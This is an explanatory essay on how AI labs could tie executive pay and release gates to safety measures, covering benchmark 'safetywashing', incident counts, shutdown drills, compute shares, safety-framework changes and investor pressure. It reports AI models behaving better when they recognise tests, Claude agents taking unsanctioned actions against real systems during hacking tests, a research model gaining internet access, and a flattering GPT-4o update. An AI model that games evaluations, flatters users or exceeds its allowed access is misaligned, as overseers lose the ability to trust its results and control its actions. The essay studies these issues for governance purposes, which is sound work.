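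The law affects how much a company's share price falls when it causes harm. BP paid tens of billions of dollars for the oil spill because American law held it responsible, and shareholders bore that cost. If courts made AI labs pay for more of the harm they caused, executives who own shares would have a stronger reason to be careful, though damages beyond the value of the company would not add to that incentive. Money would not matter in the case Coxon warned about, where a launch kills everyone, and an executive who really expected that would decide against the launch even if they owned no shares.

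Boards mostly judge the risks of pay policies by their effect on the company. Microsoft reviews each year whether its pay policies encourage dangerous risk-taking, and it concluded for 2025 that they were not reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect on Microsoft. A pay policy could pass that review even if it encouraged launches that made money for the company while harming other people.

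The same is true of its clawback policy. The board can take back pay an executive has already received if Microsoft has to correct its accounts, or if the executive committed, knew about or deliberately ignored a serious legal or compliance violation. An executive who launched an unsafe model in good faith, within the law and the company's own rules, could keep the bonus and the shares.

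## Safety measures an AI lab could reward

A board can hold executives responsible for an unsafe launch only if it has an agreed way to tell whether the launch was unsafe. AI labs could use several measures, from scores on safety tests to the share of computing power that goes to safety research. For each measure, a lab needs to know who produces the number, how a manager could improve it without making anything safer, and what it doesn't measure.

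### Scores on safety tests

The most obvious measure to reward is a score on a safety evaluation, like the invented lab's delusion test. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. Labs usually run benchmarks on their own models, but outsiders can repeat the public ones.

A safety score can rise simply because a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened with the benchmarks of the time. They ranked 26 chat models by an overall ability score, based on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and calculated how closely that ranking matched the models' ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, students' maths scores on the SAT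 and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 82%.

| What a high score on the benchmark shows | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
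| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly tracked general ability. A lab that tied bonuses to the misconceptions test would largely have paid its staff to build a more capable model, which its growth rewards already encouraged. Bonuses for making models resist jailbreaks would have rewarded an improvement that did not come automatically with greater capability.

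"Safetywashing" means presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. It can happen unintentionally. For example, people may call research safety work because a safety team did it. Google DeepMind reported a social bias score using questions that their creators meant only as a check on whether a model could read the answer in a text.

The formula behind a score can also decide what it rewards. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, adds a model's calibration error to a term that depends on how often the model is right:

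Brier score = calibration error + c(1 − c)

In this simplified version, *c* is the share of answers that are correct, the model is equally sure of every answer, and a lower score is better. If two models have no calibration error, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 95%, their scores are 0.21 and 0.0475. The more capable model's score is over four times better, although both models report their uncertainty equally accurately. Ren and colleagues found that, among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

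A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. An assistant that knows more medicine probably gives less dangerous advice. But a lab that wants to pay for extra safety work has to separate the effect of that work from the effect of a more capable model. Suppose a lab's safety score rises from 70 to 78 with a new model, while other companies' models of the same ability average 80. The score has risen eight points, but it is two points lower than the model's ability would predict. The lab could base a bonus on that comparison if the other companies published scores on the same test.

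The 2024 correlations are out of date because they came from models far weaker than today's. Ren and colleagues suspected that some older tests had measured something distinct from ability in earlier models but no longer did. A lab would need to recalculate the correlations for each new generation of models.

Outside graders now use benchmarks as one kind of evidence among many. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. Four of these are sets of safety benchmarks, while others cover areas such as whistleblowing and incident reporting. Its reviewers found that Alibaba Cloud did better than expected on benchmarks but still gave the company a D− overall, partly because it had published no safety framework.

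### Capable models that guess

A capable model can still guess when it does not know an answer. Accuracy and calibration error are only weakly linked, which suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily better at judging when it might be wrong. An outside tester can measure guessing by asking factual questions and calculating how often the model guesses instead of declining when it cannot answer correctly.

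A lab could reward its staff for lowering a model's guessing rate, which is how often the model guesses on the questions it does not answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 60 of the other 100, a rate of 60%. Another answers only 400 correctly and guesses on 60 of the other 600, a rate of 10%. The first model answers far more questions correctly, but it is also far more likely to guess on the rest.

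The guessing rate is easy to game on its own, because a model that declines to answer anything never guesses. It is also a poor measure of how many wrong answers users receive, since both models in the example give 60. A lab that rewarded a lower guessing rate would have to require that the number of correct answers did not fall.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test than it does with customers. Suppose the invented assistant endorses a delusion in 5% of real conversations where one comes up, but recognises 80% of test conversations as tests and always behaves well in those. The measured rate is

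5% × (1 − 0.8) = 1%.

If the next version recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. The product manager can report that his team has halved the problem, even though the assistant treats real users the same as before.

The same problem makes it harder to check whether a lab has corrected dangerous behaviour. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The agents had internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in the test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an investigation into why the model involved, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had done so. If a lab replays an incident like this with a newer model and sees fewer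 attacks, that could mean either that the newer model is safer or that it is better at spotting tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Paying people for the score could make this worse. A team with a bonus for a lower rate will keep whatever training changes lower it, including any that help the model tell a test from a real conversation, even if nobody on the team knows they have that effect.

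Outsiders can write and run the tests, which at least stops the team from choosing easy questions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents methods AISI developed for testing alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. But a model might recognise an outsider's test too.

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens a good result much more than a bad one, because the model may behave well only when it recognises a test. If it endorses delusions even in conversations it could have recognised as tests, the lab has still learned something worrying. A lab can therefore be more confident blocking a launch over a failed test than paying a bonus for each extra point.

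### Incidents and near misses

A lab could also count the times a model did something harmful or nearly did. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models had reached the internet because another organisation's test environment was misconfigured. AISI reported its own incident five days later.

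Such a count includes only the incidents that someone finds. AISI learned of its incident because its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The count also depends on how incidents are grouped. In its post, Anthropic describes three incidents of its own and one at AISI, then promises an analysis of "both incidents", apparently treating its three as one. A manager with a bonus for fewer incidents would have good reason to count that way, and even more reason not to search old test records.

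Near misses are more common than serious incidents but easier to hide. Suppose a lab has 40 near misses in a year and its staff report half of them, or 20. The next year, better safeguards cut the true number to 30, and a promise not to punish people who report their own mistakes raises the reporting rate to 90%. Near misses have fallen by a quarter, but the reported count has risen by 35%, to 27. A manager whose bonus depended on lowering that count would lose it after making both improvements.

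The lab could instead reward what people do after a report. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, includes investigations of misalignment incidents among its early guidelines. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. A manager could earn part of a bonus for completing investigations and making the necessary repairs. Managers could game this by investigating quickly and badly, so someone outside the team would have to read the investigations.

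### Time to repair a flaw

A lab can measure how long the responsible team takes to fix a reported flaw. Repair time is a better basis for a bonus than an incident count, because the manager controls the engineers who do the work and can see the result within weeks. The dates usually come from the team's own records.

Average repair time can be misleading. Suppose a team receives reports of ten flaws, repairs nine in two days each, and leaves the hardest one open for 200 days. Its average is two days, because the calculation includes only repaired flaws. Repairing the tenth would raise the average to almost 22 days, so the team's manager has a reason to leave it open. Counting serious flaws that remain open after a deadline avoids this problem.

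Managers could still call a serious flaw minor, or declare a flaw repaired too early. Microsoft's first repair of SharePoint would have counted as complete even though attackers could still get in. The lab could let the person who reported a flaw decide how serious it is and whether the repair works. For an AI model, that person would need to try variations of the original problem, because a team can train an assistant to handle one delusion correctly without changing how it handles others.

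Repair times cover only the flaws that people have found. A team whose product nobody tests will have a perfect record.

### Time to stop a running model

In late 2026 OpenAI reported that it can halt the output of a model that is doing something dangerous inside the company within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this. The system tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers, including training and evaluation. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other parts of its infrastructure fail. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models it tracks stop producing output.

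Suppose a lab measures how long its system takes to halt a job after someone decides to stop it. A model starts copying files it should not touch. The monitoring software raises an alert after 10 minutes, the person on duty takes another 20 minutes to decide to stop the job, and the system halts it 35 seconds later. The model has then run for 30 minutes and 35 seconds, but the metric counts only the last 35 seconds. Cutting that step to five seconds would improve the metric sevenfold but stop the model only 30 seconds sooner.

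A lab should also measure how long it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how well the company can oversee AI agents on its systems and intervene. A drill could time both steps, provided the people on duty did not know it was a drill. If they knew, they would probably decide faster than in a real incident, when stopping a job could mean losing a week of expensive training.

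OpenAI's figure is for its research computers, so it does not show how quickly the company could withdraw a product. OpenAI took three days to begin withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, mostly because it first had to realise that something was wrong.

The ability to halt a model quickly is more useful as a requirement than as a basis for bonuses. A lab could refuse to start a large training run until its shutdown system had passed a recent drill. Beyond a certain speed, halting a model even faster adds little, and a bonus for it would draw engineers away from slower parts of the process.

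### Safeguards that a lab has promised

A lab can publish the safeguards it plans to build, with dates, and reward executives for finishing them on time. Anthropic already publishes such a list, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one goal, set in February 2026 and due by January 1, 2027. Anthropic wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks of the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, did combined.

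Anthropic built an automated system, compared its findings with those of bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal complete on October 6. This goal is better than most ESG goals in executive pay because it had a date and a standard of comparison. Anthropic had also written that it was only moderately confident of success, which suggests it did not think the goal was easy. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

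The easiest way for a lab to game a completion rate is to promise little, but it can also change a promise before the deadline. Anthropic archives goals it has completed or "meaningfully modified" and keeps the older wording public. Suppose a lab sets ten goals, completes seven, rewrites two and misses one. If it leaves out the rewritten goals, it could report completing seven of eight, or 88%, even though it completed only 70% of its original list. Bonuses should depend on the original list, and someone other than the executives should decide whether a change was justified.

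A completed safeguard may also not work, or may protect against the wrong danger. It is still reasonable to reward executives for finishing the work they promised, since they control the budgets and the promised work can include projects with no commercial value.

### What outsiders find

Anthropic's comparison of its own testers with its bug bounty suggests another measure, the number of problems that outsiders found and the lab had missed. Outsiders in a bounty programme earn money by finding flaws, while a product team usually gains nothing by finding its own.

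The overlap between the two groups' findings can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws nobody has found. Suppose the invented lab's testers find 40 ways to make the assistant endorse a delusion, and outsiders working separately find 20, of which 10 are also on the lab's list. The lab's testers had found half of what the outsiders found. If the outsiders' flaws are typical, the testers have found about half of all the flaws, and the total is

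40 × 20 / 10 = 80.

Together the two groups have found 50 flaws, so by this estimate about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because some flaws are easier to find and both groups tend to find those.

The lab could pay its internal testers for increasing the share of outside testers' findings that the internal team had already recorded. A manager could game this by giving outsiders little time, limiting what they may test, or paying so little that few take part. The measure is much less useful if the people being measured control the outsiders' access. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which would make it harder to stop them from investigating awkward questions.

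A lab could also reward executives for a better grade from an outside body. In the July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a panel of seven experts gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. Executives can't set these grades themselves, but ten of the 37 indicators concern what a company discloses, and one is whether it answered the institute's survey. The five companies that answered also received the five highest overall grades. This may be because more careful companies are more open, or because answering gives reviewers more to credit. Executives rewarded for a higher grade could well disclose more before they make the lab's models safer.

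### The share of computing power

A lab can also measure the resources it devotes to safety, and computing power is the most telling measure. In the best-known case, OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team in 2023, but Fortune later reported that the team never received what it was promised.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power in the first year, doubles its total each year, and sets aside 20 units for safety every year. By the fourth year it has 800 units, so it would keep its promise in full while giving safety only 2.5% of that year's total.

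Anthropic more recently published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Gan points out that the estimate covers only one week and relies on staff labelling their work as best they could. It also leaves out the computing used to serve customers. If research took 70% of a lab's total computing, a 6% share of research would be 4.2% of the total.

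The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* is about the compute used to monitor models during development. Its percentage and Anthropic's don't show that OpenAI spends more than three times as much on safety as Anthropic, because they count different activities and divide them by different totals.

### Who should give up the chips

If a lab sets a target for safety computing, it has to take chips from other work. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to compare taking them from customers with taking them from capability research, which makes AI more powerful. The lab in the model starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Over 18 months, it advances from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Gan assumes a 75% chance of losing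 control of AI along the way if nothing changes, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Extra computing power has diminishing returns in Gan's model. If *s* is the percentage that goes to safety research, the speed at which the lab learns about safety is

½ + ½√(s / 5).

Nearly tripling the share of computing power, from 5% to 14.8%, makes the lab learn only 36% faster. If customers give up the extra chips, their share falls to 35.2% and they lose about 11.5% of the value they get from AI during the period. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

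The lab can lower the risk to 51%, with the same loss to customers, by doing more of the safety work early. In the best plan Gan found, safety work gets more than a third of all computing power at first, and its share returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Safety knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less early on, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models.

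Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of danger. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the chips that the lab will no longer need for research once it reaches its goal. Whether it would be better for customers to give up chips now instead depends partly on whether they could use those later chips. In the basic version of the model, the lab should take computing power from customers now if their share could later rise above 63.5%. If it could not, the lab should take some from capability research too. The lab should also do this when it wants a much larger increase in safety work, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last.

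The answer changes again if capability research already takes more than 64% of a lab's computing power. Capability research should then contribute computing to safety, regardless of how much customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that at least 73% of its computing expense in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety computing from capability research. But Gan acknowledges that the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so capability research alone may be below 64%.

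These percentages describe an assumed scenario, so the fall from 75% to 51% is not a forecast, but the comparison is still useful for designing a reward. If a lab tells executives to raise the safety share but not where the chips should come from, the product manager and the head of research, who both have growth targets to protect, will each argue that the other should give them up. The lab would settle that argument by naming the source before a launch is at stake.

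### Ordinary work under a safety label

A lab can raise its safety share without reallocating any computing by changing what it counts as safety research. Suppose the invented lab spends 6% of its research computing on safety research and another 9% on training the assistant on users' ratings of its replies. A manager could argue in good faith that training on ratings is safety work because it teaches the assistant to behave as people want. The lab would then report a safety share of 15%. User ratings seem to have helped make OpenAI's GPT-4o more flattering, so some of the relabelled work could even make the assistant less safe.

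The dispute is hard to settle because, as Delaney and colleagues observed, no clear boundary separates safety research from capability research. Training on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique. Ren and colleagues described researchers who present ordinary work as safety research to win grants. If a lab gave safety projects priority for chips, its own staff would have a similar reason to relabel their proposals.

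Outsiders who try to measure how much of labs' research concerns safety also have to rely on labels. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, used an AI model to judge whether labs' publications concerned safety, based on their titles. This gives a reasonable rough picture, but a lab could change its result by choosing different titles.

Gan's model compares 13 possibilities for how safety research might work, and it suggests that the boundary matters a great deal. A lab that did not know how productive its safety research would be could choose a fixed split of its chips and do almost as well as one that knew. But if it did not know whether that research also sped up capability, the chance of catastrophe could be 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary at the level of spending described above.

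Better records of computing use could help. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job's chip-hours, purpose, user, model and data, so that auditors can check whether jobs are labeled correctly. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat if a slowdown in AI development depended on it, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, auditors could confirm a large change, such as Dean and Larsen's example of capability research falling from 66% to 20%, but they couldn't tell whether safety's share had risen from 6% to 9%, which is the kind of change a yearly bonus would probably reward.

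### Pay, gate or watch

A lab can base pay on a safety measure if managers can improve it within a year and would find it easier to do the real work than to fake it. It can use a measure to decide whether a launch or training run can go ahead if the result is clear beforehand and the people who produce it lose nothing when it blocks the project. Other measures are worth collecting but lose much of their value once someone's bonus depends on them, so a lab should track them without rewarding them.

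The safety measures that are suitable for tying to pay mostly concern maintenance, such as whether a team fixed a known flaw or finished a promised safeguard. None of them would show that a new model was too dangerous to release. Even with well-designed bonuses, the decision to hold back such a model therefore depends mainly on gates, the conditions a model must meet before release.

| Measure | Harm or safeguards? | Who produces the number | What managers could do when it conflicts with growth | Best use |
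|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test scores | Safeguards | The lab or outside testers | Choose easy questions or train on the test | Gate |
| Guessing when unsure | Safeguards | Outside testers | Make the model decline too many questions | Pay, if correct answers do not fall |
| Incidents and near misses | Both | Staff who report them | Stop looking or reporting | Watch |
| Serious flaws open past a deadline | Safeguards | The product team, with repairs confirmed by whoever reported the flaw | Call serious flaws minor | Pay |
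| Time to stop a running model | Safeguards | Engineers, through drills | Announce drills in advance or hesitate in a real case | Gate |
| Promised safeguards finished on time | Safeguards | Executives, unless outsiders judge completion | Promise little or rewrite the goal | Pay, if outsiders judge completion |
| Flaws that outsiders found and the lab missed | Safeguards | Outside testers | Limit outsiders' access | Pay, if someone else controls access |
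| Grades from outside bodies | Mostly safeguards | Expert reviewers | Publish more without changing much | Watch |
| Safety's share of computing power | Neither, since it counts spending | The lab's own records | Relabel ordinary work as safety | Watch |

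## Release thresholds, and the investors and rivals who press on them

A release gate could let the invented lab settle the September argument in advance. The rule might be that no version of the assistant can launch while it endorses delusions in more than 1% of test conversations. The product manager could not make up for a result of 3% with a million new users. A manager who fails a gate in a bonus formula loses money but can still launch, whereas a release gate stops the launch.

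People who want the launch will therefore argue about the test, the 1% limit, or whether this case is an exception, and they will argue hardest when a delay would cost the most.

### The parts of a safety framework

AI labs write release thresholds into safety frameworks, policies that specify which test results require which safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of these frameworks included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

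OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for models that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and staff test models against them. A model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.

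Because the thresholds describe abilities and tests produce scores, somebody has to decide whether a model that answers 80% of laboratory questions correctly would give a novice "meaningful" help, and whether a filter that blocks most such questions reduces the risk "sufficiently". A framework also has to specify who makes these decisions and who can change the rules.

Models also gain abilities between tests. Anthropic's first policy therefore required a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold, measured in effective computing power (the amount used in training, adjusted for improvements in method). If a lab repeats its tests each time effective computing power grows fourfold, a model that has just passed should still be below the threshold at the next test. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates because it thought the science of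 testing was too immature to support a precise figure. The change log in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records this and many later changes.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. That version required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

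Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
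| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |

Neither promise applies if one careless competitor is level with Anthropic. In April the company added that it might also pause in other cases, and the July version says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful lab stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement to Business Insider in which the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

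*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains a second reason for the change. Under the old rule, Anthropic might have had to stop work if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, so it had an incentive not to make that declaration. Removing the penalty may make a lab's risk assessments more honest, but it also makes them less able to halt the lab's work.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened some future ones. For example, protection against theft by the most capable governments became a recommendation to the whole industry. The company also raised its threshold for AI that automates AI research, from a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher to one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into a single year.

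Anthropic has since revised that threshold twice. In July it clarified that a model would not cross it if progress stayed at its usual pace, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Suppose the easy ideas run out, so that people working alone would advance at 40% of the old rate, but AI tools make them 2.5 times as productive. Progress continues at the old rate, so the model does not cross the threshold, although more than half of the progress now depends on AI. Anthropic's reasoning is defensible, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement and a steady trend may well continue. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it would have to meet the stricter requirements if one had.

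### Whether it had been a promise

The old commitment was never absolute, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, acknowledges that people could easily have thought Anthropic was making a commitment it could not back out of, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong post recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

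Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some that no lab's safety commitments could be trusted. Williams and Freund, writing for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, were less critical. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new requirement to publish regular reports on overall risk. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it released especially capable models. They also worried that companies that had copied Anthropic's framework would now back away from their commitments too.

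Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one lab pauses while reckless rivals move ahead, had not yet arisen. So Anthropic changed the rule before it had to obey or break it. This is better than breaking the rule, but it means the strictest part of the best-known safety framework was never tested.

### Two labs that did stop

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

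OpenAI then changed its practices. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. It requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. It also introduced safety cases, where previously the absence of a known problem might have been enough.

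An AI lab can evidently withstand an eleven-day pause, even with rivals close behind. But OpenAI kept selling its existing products, so the pause delayed only future revenue, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. A six-month pause would be much harder to withstand.

The September pause also came after something had gone wrong. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and criticised the company for relying on trial and error. He said OpenAI's "culture is broken", according to Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

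Both could be right. Trial and error worked fairly well for the flattering GPT-4o update, because OpenAI could restore the old version within days. It also produced better rules after the September incident. But a lab can learn this way only from errors it can reverse, and it would not get a second attempt with a model that had escaped its control. A gate is supposed to stop the first error, so its value depends on the lab imposing it beforehand.

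On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that he called the decision proactive and said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the step as a pause on general release. That differs from a training delay because a lab that delays only the release can keep using a new model internally to build the next one.

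Nine months after dropping its promise to delay models, Anthropic delayed one. This supports its claim that it would still consider pausing, but no published threshold required the delay, and the executives who chose it could have decided otherwise.

### Who can change the rule

At Anthropic, several groups have some power over a threshold or the people who apply it:

| Who | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
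| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy | Judge the risk, decide whether to proceed, and propose changes to the policy | The board must approve changes |
| Board of directors | Approves changes to the policy | Must consult the trust |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board and approves outside reviewers | Has no veto over most changes to the policy |
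| Seven founders | Hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters | Do not elect the trust's directors |
| Public shareholders | Share the other 49.9% | Cannot outvote the founders |

The trust has a stronger role in one case. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This is a useful check on the argument a lab under competitive pressure is most likely to make.

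In October 2026 the trust had four trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, and concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule it. The employees' special voting shares have no economic value of their own, but many employees also own ordinary shares that gain from growth.

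The founders' voting share protects the company from impatient stockholders, but it also makes it harder for stockholders to restrain the founders if they become impatient. If the founders cannot agree how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders lose this share once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

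Anthropic's public-benefit duty lets directors delay a model, but it does not set a release threshold or require them to keep one. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, not people harmed by a model.

OpenAI gives its nonprofit foundation more direct control. Its business also became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety and security committee of the foundation can require safeguards or stop a particular model's release, whereas Anthropic's trust mostly acts by choosing directors. All the foundation's directors joined the company's board except the committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, directors deciding safety questions must consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. This is clearer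 than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests.

Formal powers can still fail when people try to use them. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Although the dispute was not about a model's test results, a committee that blocked a valuable release could face the same threat from employees, many of whom would lose money if the company's valuation fell.

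### Funding tied to revenue

Investors can put pressure on a release threshold without holding votes. Amazon and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes except where the law requires them. But Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to contracts filed with Anthropic's share sale and reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't tell whether a six-week delay would put the money at risk.

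Such a target works like the product manager's target of 50 million users. Suppose the invented lab will receive $10 billion if its revenue reaches $30 billion by December, and in September it expects $30.5 billion. A delay that cost $1 billion in sales would make it miss the target and lose the $10 billion as well. The evaluator's request would look far more expensive than it had in June, although the danger had not changed. To avoid this, an investor could extend the deadline by the length of any safety delay that an independent body had approved.

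Anthropic also needs revenue to pay for computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts its future computing and infrastructure leases at $417 billion. That is more than six years of sales at its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, a figure from Mowshowitz. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of chip rent in notes instead of cash. Most of the notes would charge 9% interest, which Anthropic would add to the debt each quarter. If it issued all of them at that rate, the debt would grow by about $3.9 billion in the first year, whether or not Anthropic released a new model.

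Anthropic can still afford a short delay. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand, and its leases run for years. Those commitments would matter more if a safety problem took a year or two to solve, because the company signed them expecting much higher revenue.

Public investors may tolerate delays better than executives fear. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because of its public-benefit duty. When the company announced its delay in November, its shares opened about 7% higher. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially since rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Investors may also have liked Amodei's request, in the same announcement, for rules that would slow competitors too. Still, the delay did not cause the immediate drop in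 share price that a chief executive might cite as a reason not to delay.

### Why restraint may not last

A lab that delays a release can lose users to a rival that doesn't. Suppose the invented lab and its only rival each have a new assistant that needs six more weeks of repairs. If only one launches now, 1.5 million users switch to it from the other. If both launch or both wait, nobody switches. Each lab ends up with more users by launching, whatever the other does, so both may launch even if they would have preferred that both wait.

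*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the race for AI market share as existential for the companies. Trout adds that a lab pays for its own safety research while rivals benefit from the results, and that one lab's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation. Each lab therefore has reason to spend less on preventing a disaster than would be best for all of them.

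Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment also implies that restraint by one lab could make the world less safe. That could happen only if the pause made the other labs more dangerous. Suppose five labs each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, so the chance of at least one is 4.9%. If one lab stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 3.9%. The pause would increase the overall risk only if the risk at each of the other four rose above about 1.25%, perhaps because they no longer had a careful competitor to imitate or could not use its safety research. Nobody has measured whether a pause would have such a large effect. The argument also suits any company that would rather not stop, since every lab can regard itself as the careful one.

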